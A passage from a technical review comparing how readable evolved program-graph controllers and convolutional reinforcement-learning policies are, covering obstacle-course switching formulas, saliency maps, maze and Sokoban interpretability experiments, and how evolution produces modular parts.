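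| 4 | −0.09 | −7.04 | 0.14 | second team |

This matches the published account if 0 is Wall, 2 and 3 are Jump and Stairs in either order, and 1 and 4 are Down and Maze. The second team shows which of the last two is which:

| Obstacle number | Distance to centre | Back shin | p3 | p4 | p5 | Decision goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | 0 | −2.14 | 0.80 | −0.04 | A3 |
| 1 | 4 m | −0.7 | 13.98 | 0.80 | −0.04 | A2 |
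| 1 | 0 m | 0 | −2.14 | −23.3 | 0.06 | A4 |
| 4 | 4 m | 0 | −1.12 | 0.40 | −0.04 | A3 |
| 4 | 0 m | 0 | −1.12 | 3.95 | 0.06 | A3 |

Number 1 behaves like Down and number 4 like Maze. With this numbering, the switching can be put into words:

```
Wall            → A1
Jump or Stairs  → A0
Maze            → A3
Down            → A2 if the back shin is below about −34 degrees
                  A4 otherwise, if the centre is within about 0.5 m
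                  A3 otherwise
```

This summary holds roughly while the front shin is between 5 and 50 degrees and the front foot is at a negative angle. It may also explain why p3 and p4 alternate in the tunnel. As the runner moves, its back shin probably swings past −34 degrees and back every few steps, and each crossing changes the winner. Anyone with the simulator could check this by recording the back shin's angle at every switch, and could also check whether A4 takes over about half a metre before the centre.

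So a person can read these formulas well enough to make new predictions about the switching, which is more than the analysis of the labyrinth champion allowed. But recovering the numbering also required knowing what the runner does at each obstacle.

The numbers are also only labels for the obstacles, but the formulas use them as quantities. The tangent of 4 has no meaning when 4 stands for a maze. Swapping the numbers for the maze and the wall would make the controller choose the wrong nodes, even though the obstacles would be the same.

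### Rules outside the formula

If Wall is number 0, p1 divides by zero, and the result depends on the software, which the formula doesn't show. *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual method in genetic programming as returning a preset value, such as 1 or the numerator. The software in *Using Genetic Programming to Model Software* (2013) returns 1, and Kelly's software stores zero. In ordinary computer arithmetic, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, dividing a nonzero number by zero gives plus or minus infinity, and an invalid operation gives NaN ("not a number").

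With the same joint angles as before, these rules lead to different decisions at the wall:

| Result of dividing by zero | Bid of p1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity, with the appropriate sign | ∞ | p1 |
| 0 | −7.19 | p2 |
| 1 | −13.20 | p2 |
| The numerator | −6.59 | p2 |

Only the first rule lets p1 win at the wall, so the runner's software probably uses ordinary arithmetic for division. Dividing by zero then makes p1 a wall detector, because infinity beats every finite bid. This works only when the front foot is at a negative angle. At a positive angle, p1 bids minus infinity and the decision goes to the second team.

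The logarithm in p2 causes a similar problem. When the front shin is at a slightly negative angle, p2 takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. Suppose the runner is at the tunnel with its front shin at −0.3 radians, so that p0 bids −0.58 and p1 bids −6.59. If the software counts an undefined bid as zero, p2 wins and the second team takes over. If it counts an undefined bid as the lowest possible bid, p0 wins and the runner enters the tunnel using the node for jumps and stairs. Vacher and colleagues don't state which rule the software follows, and neither do Desnos and colleagues, whose library they used.

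Other evolved programs have made use of such rules too. The software that Wilson and colleagues used to evolve Atari programs replaces undefined and infinite results with zero and limits every result to the range from −1 to 1. They found programs that produced constants by feeding functions out-of-range values.

Even the function names in the evolved programs can mislead a reader about what the programs compute. "ADD" returns half the sum of its inputs. The standard deviation function works normally on an image, but if its input is a single number, it returns that number unchanged.

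### Functions that are hard to estimate

Because p0 contains a tangent, a small change in an input can change its bid sharply, whereas in a linear formula the effect would always be small and predictable. For obstacle 2, the bid goes from −146 to 122 when the front shin angle goes from 0.08 to 0.10 radians, a change of about one degree. A person can calculate either bid but could hardly guess one from the other.

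Controllers could be evolved without such functions, but they might perform worse. Desnos and colleagues tested this on the game Frostbite, evolving policies five times with each of two instruction sets. One set had only the four basic operations and a comparison, and the other added cosine, logarithm and exponential. After 400 generations, the champions averaged 4,626 points with the simpler set and 8,042 with the larger one. The worst run with the extra functions reached 6,450 points, more than the 5,470 of the best run without them. This is only one game, but it shows that simpler instructions may lower performance substantially.

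### What simplification removes

People rarely read evolved programs in their original form. They first remove *dead code*, which has no effect on the output. Kelly's method finds dead code in a list of instructions by working backwards from the bid. Wilson and colleagues similarly traced programs made of connected nodes from the outputs back to the inputs, marking every node on the way as active. Usually only a small portion of the nodes are active.

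Dead code also changes over time without affecting what the program does. Like Kelly and Heywood's software, Gegelati, the library behind the runner, rejects new programs that behave like existing ones and mutates them again. A program changed only in a dead line fails this check, so the software keeps mutating it until its behavior changes, and the altered dead line can stay in the program.

A second step removes code that has only a small effect. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. They found that repeated changes made the programs large and redundant, and so harder to interpret. Each program returns several features, whose weighted sum is the estimate. After removing dead code, the software drops features whose weight is less than about 5 per cent of the largest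 weight, then removes any code that only those features needed.

Removing dead code leaves the output the same for every input, but dropping a feature changes it, sometimes more than slightly. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.01 still adds 10 to the estimate if its value is 1,000. Weights are therefore a good guide to which features can be dropped only if the features have similar ranges.

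Programs that store values in registers need another kind of clean-up, because one register may hold several unrelated values in turn. Here is an invented example:

```
1. A = pixel 812 − pixel 40
2. B = A × A
3. A = pixel 3,305
4. A = A − B
```

Register A holds the difference between two pixels in line 2, but a third pixel by line 4. Substituting each value where the program uses it gives a single formula, pixel 3,305 − (pixel 812 − pixel 40)². This formula has no registers and is easy to calculate, but neither it nor any simplification of it explains why anyone would square the difference between those two pixels.

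Algebra can shorten formulas further. Several minus signs in the runner's formulas do nothing, since cos(−x) equals cos(x). The two inside the logarithm in p2 cancel out, which leaves:

```
p2 = −0.064 × log(0.416 × sin(0.856 × front shin))
```

This form makes it easier to see what p2 does. A sine is at most 1, so the logarithm's argument is at most 0.416, and p2 therefore bids at least 0.057 whenever it is defined. It bids more than 0.4 only when the front shin is within about a third of a degree of zero. In practice, p2 is close to a constant that p0 has to beat, and replacing it with 0.15 would give the same decision in most situations. This description is much more useful than the formula, but it isn't exact.

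### Thirty programs without an explanation

Vacher and colleagues show when the runner uses A1 but not how A1 gets it over a wall, because they do not explain the 30 programs that move the joints.

The gap matters most for A0, which the runner uses at both Jump and Stairs. On a scale where 1 is the average score of agents trained on that obstacle alone, the champion scores 0.77 at Stairs but only 0.16 at Jump. Agents trained only on Wall score about the same at Jump, 0.17 (80.3 points, against 467.6 for agents trained on Jump), so the champion has hardly learned to jump. The path to A0 is equally easy to follow at both obstacles, but it doesn't show that the runner will usually fail at Jump.

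To explain the failure, a reader would have to study the six programs in A0 together, because all six joints move at once and each affects the balance of the whole body. A first attempt could use the simpler agents in Gegelati's *GECCO 2025 Artefacts*, the files behind Vacher's earlier paper, which include code generated from the best agents and recordings of their inputs and actions. Each of these agents has only one task, so a reader could study its joint programs without having to follow any switching between nodes.

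### Strategies in Atari programs

Wilson and colleagues tried to explain both what their programs do and how the programs choose actions. Each program has at most 40 nodes and receives the screen as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. It produces one value for each joystick action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. To find a program's strategy, the researchers studied its active nodes and watched their values while it played.

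In Kung-Fu Master, where the player fights off attackers from both sides, the evolved program mostly alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways step. It usually chooses the punch based only on the average value of one colour grid. The punch defeats the enemies and avoids about half of the bullets, and the steps help dodge some attackers. The evolved programs averaged 57,400 points, compared with 22,736 for a human tester and 40,835 for the best deep agent in the comparison.

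One author then tried the crouching punch by hand, scored better than when playing normally, and now uses no other attack in this game. This is only one player, who had also built the system. Still, it is good evidence of understanding, because the explanation helped a person play better.

An early program for Centipede was even simpler. It ignored the screen and moved down and to the left while firing on every frame. This worked well because the bottom left corner is safe from most enemies. Later programs dodged enemies, but most returned to the same corner afterwards.

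The Boxing program is harder to explain. It reacts to its opponent and traps the other boxer against the ropes with a series of jabs. Wilson and colleagues describe this behaviour clearly but do not trace it to particular nodes as they do for the crouching punch. They write only that the program can be read, is more complex and does more with its input.

Wilson and colleagues evolved programs for 61 games and discuss three of them in detail. The two they explain most fully have strategies that can be described in one sentence, and one of these does not use the screen at all. They attribute such simple play to selecting programs by total score, since a safe position and one good attack can score higher than a more varied strategy. If so, the programs are easy to read partly because the games reward simple strategies. A small deep network that pressed the same buttons would be just as easy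 to describe, although proving that it did not use the screen would take more work.

The drawings of these programs are also simplified. For Kung-Fu Master, Wilson and colleagues left out every output that never became active in the observed games, together with the nodes leading to it. This makes the drawing clearer, but the omitted outputs could become active in play that wasn't observed. In the Centipede program, the omitted outputs lead only to empty or constant zero inputs, so leaving them out is safe for every possible screen.

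### Programs that write and read memory

The labyrinth champion and the runner's six formulas use only the current input. Smith and Heywood (2024), in *Interpreting Tangled Program Graphs Under Partially Observable Dota 2 Invoker Tasks*, evolved agents that need memory for six tasks in Dota 2, an online battle game. The agent receives 310 numbers at each step, but these do not include everything it needs to know, so it must also use information stored earlier.

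The agents store this information in numbered memory cells. Smith and Heywood found that the programs had evolved separate roles that nobody assigned in advance. Small subsets of the 310 inputs determine when the agent writes to memory, while the programs that define its actions mostly read from memory and make little direct use of the game's inputs.

The agents came to choose specific actions more often in tasks about blocking or evading an opponent, while in more open-ended tasks they combined several behaviours.

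This division helps a reader because a short list of inputs shows what the agent responds to when it stores something, which rules out many of the 310 inputs. The reader can also study storing and acting separately, at least at first.

But reading an action program alone becomes less informative. Suppose an agent retreats whenever cell 7 holds a larger number than cell 3. The rule is as short as any of the runner's formulas, but a reader can't tell what it means in the game without knowing what the two cells contain. Cell 7 might hold the opponent's distance from two seconds ago, or a number that another program stored for a different purpose. If several programs can write to the same cell, its meaning may change during a game.

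Substituting values into a single formula, as in the pixel example, is also harder, because the value in a cell may have come from any earlier step, and that step may itself have depended on memory. To explain one action, a reader would need a log of which program last wrote to each cell, when, and what the agent observed at the time.

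## How far can convolutional policies be taken apart?

Like the memory cells of the Dota 2 agents, the numbers stored in a deep network are unlabelled, but there are far more of them. Researchers have mostly used experiments to work out what they mean. They guess what a number means, change it while the agent plays, and check whether the agent reacts as predicted. Their results are the best test of the claim by Bayer and colleagues that behaviour is harder to decompose when a convolutional network produces it.

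### What makes a network hard to read

Most programs in a tangled program graph don't run on a given frame, so a reader can follow the path through those that do. A convolutional policy uses every weight for every decision. Some units output zero, so the weights applied to those outputs have no effect, but the set of such units differs from frame to frame, and nothing marks which units belong together.

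One unit can also respond to several features. Suppose the first of three units responds to saws and platforms, the second to platforms and coins, and the third to saws and coins. Each outputs 1 when one of its objects is present and 0 otherwise. Then (first − second + third) / 2 is 1 for a saw and 0 for a platform or a coin. A later layer can therefore detect saws perfectly, although someone examining the units one by one would not find one that responds only to saws.

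Training doesn't specify what each hidden unit in a convolutional policy is for. An evolved program outputs a bid or an action, but later layers may use a hidden unit's output for anything.

Convolution makes a policy easier to interpret in one way: each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel, whose positions correspond to positions in the image. If a channel's values are high wherever the enemy is, a person can see this without reading any weights. The most successful analyses all rely on this correspondence.

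### Saliency maps

The earliest popular method leaves the inside of the network alone and asks which parts of the screen matter. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the frame at a time and measured how much the network's scores for the actions changed:

```
saliency of a patch = ½ × sum over actions of (score − score after blurring)²
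```

For example, the scores for three actions might be 2, 1 and 0.5. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0.5, the saliency is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Repeating this across the screen gives a heat map. However, a patch can be salient without affecting the action. If blurring it raises all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

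The saliency maps changed how Greydanus and colleagues understood their Pong agent. It often won points with a shot the opponent couldn't return, and they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen first. But just before the shot, the agent's own paddle was salient and the ball hardly was. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works against this predictable opponent. This is plausible, but they blurred only the current frame and the agent has a memory, so it may have been using the ball's position from earlier frames.

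They also tested the method on a case with a known answer by adding pixels to the screen that revealed an expert's next move. They trained one set of agents with these hints and another with random ones. Nobody could tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Of 31 students, 35 per cent picked the agent without useful hints as the more robust one after watching videos, and 58 per cent did so after also seeing the maps.

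People often use saliency maps to explain an agent's strategy without testing the explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used these maps. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations with a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects. In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If so, the gap should have remained salient when they moved the whole wall sideways, but its saliency depended strongly on where it was. In Amidar, a maze game, enemies seemed more salient when they were close, but measurements showed almost no relationship between distance and saliency, even when the researchers moved the enemies.

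The displayed score in Amidar was also highly salient. Changing it in different ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency hardly changed. So the agent used the score, but the map could not show how. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five such methods on four games, using measures such as whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned.

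The list of pixels that an evolved program reads is exact, which is an advantage over a saliency map, but it doesn't explain what the agent does with those pixels any better than the map does. For instance, the suggestion that the ViZDoom agent was checking its weapon is the kind of claim that Atrey and colleagues criticised.

### Objects in a platform game

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined the internals of a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and circular saws. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and it fails only about one level in 200.

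They grouped third-layer channels that tended to be active together into a smaller number of features, then named each feature after the image patches that activated it most. The names include "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle", but also "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", so some features remained mixed even after grouping. Features that made sense were much harder to find in the other four layers.

These features explained some of the network's mistakes. Its estimated chance of success once dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step because it misidentified the agent's crouching figure as a saw.

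To test the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of danger. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

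The damage was selective, as a good breakdown requires. The edit for saws left the agent's other abilities intact, but the edit for enemies moving left also somewhat affected how the agent responded to enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

The edit made the agent only partly blind to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them. The edit produced only about 39 per cent of that effect, and further editing could not raise this above about 50 per cent without harming other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws.

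We can also know what a network detects without knowing what goal it has learned. Koch, Langosco and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent had learned to move right instead of going for the coin. In normal levels the coin is at the right-hand end, so both behaviors take the agent to it. Even if such a network contained a coin detector, anyone who relied on it to predict the agent's path would be wrong once the coin was moved.

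### One goal in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with a similar flaw. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. It learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

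The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of values. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze, and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, but they also affect the agent in some other way.

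The researchers could even redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 values to 5.5, as if there were cheese at that spot, and the agent often went there. Across small mazes, its average probability of taking the right step towards the chosen square was 0.647, compared with 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At these rates, editing all 11 channels doubles the chance of taking ten right steps in a row, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network has other ways of tracking it that they did not find.

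Other edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The difference therefore does not simply encode how strongly the agent pursues cheese.

Large edits can also be misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions often push a network into internal states that never occur naturally. Such a state can activate normally dormant mechanisms, so the experiment seems to confirm a wrong explanation. Copying values from another maze is safer than inserting 5.5 by hand, although the copied values may not fit with the rest of the network.

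### Plans in Sokoban

The most detailed account of a convolutional policy so far comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Networks called DRCs play it very well. They have three convolutional layers, each with 32 channels of memory, and run all three layers three times before each move. They have no built-in model of the game or procedure for looking ahead, and researchers wanted to know whether they had learned to plan anyway.

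Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first guessed what a plan would contain. For each square, the network might store the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never", if the agent won't do so again.

The test for this information used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained to predict the two directions from the 32 memory values at a square. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it is very unlikely to compute a plan by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

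The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes change when one turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was still planning.

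A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. By adding the probe's own weights to the memory, they marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long one with its direction. They counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with those of random probes:

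| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random probe | Box's route | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random probes were surprisingly high, and for the agent's route they varied by more than 30 points between probes. Some random changes are evidently enough to stop the agent from taking the short route. The real probes still did much better in most cases, but the result for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak.

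### Reading the channels directly

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that a person can read the plan without probes. They examined all 96 memory channels of another DRC network by eye. In 20 of them, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. In ten others, it means the agent itself will step from there in a particular direction, and 29 more combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the next action, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 are unlabeled because the researchers found no pattern in them.

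Some path channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others, the long-term channels, store later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second move in a long-term channel until the first is done.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values a group of channels carried over from the previous step, but still let the network calculate new ones from the current board. This keeps the network closer to its normal states than setting everything to zero. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because the first group is larger, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

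They then tried to make the agent take a different action by editing the channels according to their labels:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box movements | 86.3% |
| Agent movements | 53.2% |
| Box movements, using an earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movements, using an earlier probe | 20.7% |

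The top two rows are less impressive than they look because their channels come just before the output. The box channels are better evidence. The agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the test also included moves where it was pushing one.

Because the channels have clear meanings, the filters between them become readable too. One type of filter extends a route by a square at a time. Here is a simplified example for the channel that means "push right", with a box on square 1 and its target on square 6:

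```
square             1    2    3    4    5    6
board              box                      target
at first           →                   →
one pass later     →    →         →    →
two passes later   →    →    →    →    →
```

Other filters make the directions compete, so the strongest at a square suppresses the rest. When the researchers set the filters between "down" and "right" to zero, two equally good routes stayed active and the network no longer selected one. Walls produce negative values, and the filters that extend a route also carry these values back along it until the route disappears. Forcing these values to be positive stopped routes from fading in 85 per cent of tests on long-term channels and 49 per cent of tests on short-term ones.

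This account predicts that the network prefers whichever route connects first. Watching the agent would not suggest this, because it normally picks the shorter route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the prediction by starting the network with two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead, it chose the shorter one.

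They also used the account to fix a failure. The network learned on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. Making the filters that maintain the memory 1.2 times as strong raised the size of the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. However, the network's last layer only fits the original board, so for these tests they replaced it with a small classifier whose output matches that layer's 78 per cent of the time.

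The account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. The labels are also rough. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the moves that followed. The correlation was 0.66 for the box channels but only 0.48 for the channels that combine directions, not much higher than the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because their simple method misses a lot of what the channels do.

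An automatic version of the labelling found similar channels in four more networks trained separately, so the result is not peculiar to one network. Sokoban is unusually well suited to this analysis, though, because its squares match the grid of the network's memory and a plan consists of one arrow per square. A first-person view of a maze does not match the grid in this way.

### Splitting up the weights

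*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) looks for a network's parts in combinations of memory values instead of channels. The behaviour of its navigation policy usually takes about 250 steps to settle, but only about 50 if the policy starts with the memory of a run that has already settled. It still takes only about 50 when a few combinations keep their values and the rest of the memory is random, so those combinations must contain what the policy needs to navigate.

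Parameter decomposition goes further and splits the weights themselves. Here is an invented layer with two inputs and two outputs, written as the sum of two components:

```
weights      component 1    component 2
 3   −1         1    1         2   −2
 3    1    =    2    2    +    1   −1
```

Component 1 adds the two inputs, and component 2 subtracts the second input from the first. If the inputs are 4 and 4, component 2 contributes nothing, and component 1 alone gives the correct outputs, 8 and 16. If they are 4 and −4, only component 2 contributes, and the outputs are 16 and 8. All four weights take part in both calculations, but only one component is active in each. With inputs of 4 and 0, both components are active, so whether a split is useful depends on which inputs occur.

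*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. The first method of this kind, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), worked on three toy models. For each batch of inputs, it selected a fixed number of the components that seemed to matter most. The later method instead learns to estimate which components matter (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

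In May 2026, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied a newer version to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model has 67 million weights, according to *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*. They think the approach is more or less ready for larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component by what it reads and writes, which makes the component sound rather like a small program.

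The method has been demonstrated on toy models and language models, but it seems to have no published application to a game-playing policy so far. Convolutional filters are also made of weights, so I see no obvious reason why the method could not work on a convolutional policy. It would give a network something like the short list of active programs that a tangled program graph provides without extra analysis, though a person would still have to work out what each component does.

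### Effort and evidence compared

Evolved programs take much less work to start reading. The runner's switching fits into six formulas, while Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect 96 channels and could build on several earlier studies of the same type of network. But nobody has explained the runner's 30 joint programs, so the difference in effort is clear only for the switching.

The evidence for the network accounts is generally stronger. Hilton, Mini, Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues all changed the parts they had identified and measured the effect on behaviour. The published analyses of the labyrinth champion and the runner describe how the agent moves or which program wins, but not what happens when a given program is removed. Perhaps researchers who study networks have to experiment because they can't see where the parts are, whereas the parts look obvious in a diagram of a program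 graph.

A record of which part is active is a poor substitute for testing what happens when that part is removed. *Prism* (2026) describes a deep policy for a board game that assigns each position to one of a set of learned concepts. Removing the most common concept, which applied to 33 per cent of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 points, while removing another that applied to 15.4 per cent lowered it by 48.2 points. In a controller whose small programs bid for control, the program that wins most of the bids could likewise matter less than one that wins fewer.

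*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues that studying trained networks is more promising than building interpretable policies, because such policies struggle with complex tasks. It also warns that methods for explaining networks often have little predictive power. The Sokoban work is an encouraging exception, but it took years of research on one type of agent in one game.

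The same experiments would be easier to interpret on evolved programs. Editing one channel in a convolutional network changes the inputs of every later layer, so a surprising result may come from an unnatural internal state. Removing a program from a graph without shared memory doesn't disturb the other programs in this way, though the agent might still end up in unfamiliar places.

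## What makes learning produce separable parts?

Removing a part of a controller is informative only if different parts have learned different jobs. Neither evolution nor gradient training has to produce this separation, because a controller whose parts share jobs can score just as well. Some conditions lead to separate parts fairly reliably, though most of the evidence comes from neural networks and logic circuits rather than programs.

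### Tasks that need different behaviours

Dividing a controller's work brings little benefit if one way of moving succeeds everywhere. When Vacher and colleagues looked for a test of their program graphs, they found this problem in an existing benchmark. It changes the body size of their two-legged runner, but agents evolved on the normal body also did well on altered ones. They therefore built the course with five obstacles, each in its own ten-metre section and at a slightly random position so that agents can't memorise it.

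To check that the obstacles need different behaviours, they evolved plain agents (sets of joint programs without teams) on one obstacle at a time and tested them on the others. On the published scale, agents score 1 on the obstacle they trained on, and none scored above 0.12 on any other. This scale seems to subtract the lowest score at each obstacle before dividing. Without that subtraction, the highest score on an untrained obstacle is 0.20, because agents trained on Stairs average 131 points at Maze and agents trained on Maze average 662. Even agents that never trained on an obstacle get 98 points there, probably for the distance they cover before they get stuck. The obstacles are therefore close to independent on either scale.

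Vacher and colleagues then trained both plain agents and graphs on all five obstacles, with two methods of selection. In tournament selection, small random groups of agents compete on their overall score. Lexicase selection is the method that ranks agents on one obstacle at a time, in random order. With five obstacles, a specialist's own obstacle comes first in a fifth of the draws, so the specialist is almost certain to survive if there are many places to fill. The effect is visible in the best score that any agent in the population reached at Stairs, averaged over ten runs:

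| Agents | Tournament selection | Lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Graphs | 0.63 | 0.99 |

These scores can come from agents that are good at nothing else. When a single agent had to face all five obstacles, graphs with lexicase selection beat the other three combinations. Each p-value was below 0.005, and each difference in average score was more than twice the typical spread between runs. With tournament selection, the graphs did about as well as the plain agents. Graphs let evolution combine specialists, but this apparently helps little if selection eliminates the specialists first.

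*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) describes a similar effect in gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. The network can become more modular when selection favours new patterns of gene activity in a particular part of the body. The paper suggests that modules evolve because they reduce interference between groups of genes.

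People supplied much of the division into tasks in the obstacle experiment. The agents received the obstacle's number as an input, which makes switching much easier to evolve. This doesn't explain why the graphs won, since the plain agents received the number too. Lexicase selection also needs a separate score for each task, which Vacher and colleagues acknowledge requires prior knowledge. The labyrinth comes with no such list of tasks, so an agent would have to discover for itself that corners and corridors need different treatment.

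The experiment also measured scores rather than how separate the parts were. Better performance on several tasks is only indirect evidence of separate parts, and the champion still uses the same action node for two obstacles.

### Goals that change

Changing the task during evolution can produce modules, even if the agent isn't told which task it faces. Kashtan and Alon studied this in 2005 by switching between goals that share sub-problems but combine them differently.

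A standard example is an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns count as objects. One goal is to report whether both sides contain an object, and another is to report whether either side does. A network with a separate detector for each side can switch goals by changing only how it combines the two answers, whereas a network that mixes all eight pixels from the start may have to change in several places at once.

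Suppose each generation has 1,000 offspring, and any particular change occurs in one of every 1,000. A network that needs one change to meet a new goal will adapt in about a generation. A network that needs two changes, neither of which helps alone, may take about 1,000 generations, because only one offspring in a million will have both. If the goal switches every 20 generations, descendants of the first network will usually outcompete those of the second.

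Kashtan and Alon concluded that repeated changes of goal seem to guide a population towards networks that are close to good solutions for every goal, and that these networks seem to be modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later described the process with a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

Whether changing goals produce modularity depends on how they change. According to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), randomly changing goals did not produce modularity, and modularity declines once the goals stop varying. The decline is a problem for anyone who wants to evolve a modular controller and then refine it on one fixed task.

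Kelly and Heywood's three-game policies also evolved under changing goals, since the game switched every ten generations. But Centipede and Frostbite don't obviously combine the same sub-problems, so this theory gives little reason to expect modules in these policies. A better test would use labyrinths with the same kinds of corners and doors in different arrangements.

### A price on connections

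Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found a cause of separable parts that works even when the goal never changes. They evolved networks on the retina task to detect objects on both sides. In half of the runs, they selected only for correct answers. In the other half, they also favoured networks with short connections, but applied this criterion only a quarter of the time.

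They measured modularity with a number called Q. It is the share of connections that lie inside groups, minus the share one would expect if the connections were random. If a network consists of two equal groups with no connections between them, Q is 0.5. After 25,000 generations, with 50 runs of each kind, the results were:

| | Correct answers only | Connection cost added |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
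| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

The networks evolved with a penalty on connections also adapted faster when Clune and colleagues changed the goal. After solving the first goal perfectly, they needed a median of 3 generations to switch from "both sides" to "either side", compared with 65 for networks evolved without the penalty. Switching in the opposite direction took 12 generations instead of 222.5.

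To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found perfect networks at every level of modularity, so selecting for correct answers alone doesn't favour modules. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were all highly modular. Selecting for less wiring may also have improved performance, because it leaves fewer connections for evolution to adjust.

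The connection cost still raised Q to 0.35 when Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the left and right inputs, so the result does not depend on keeping them separate. A cost based on the number of connections rather than their length also worked. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a connection cost can also produce a hierarchy of modules. Without the cost, their networks didn't become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

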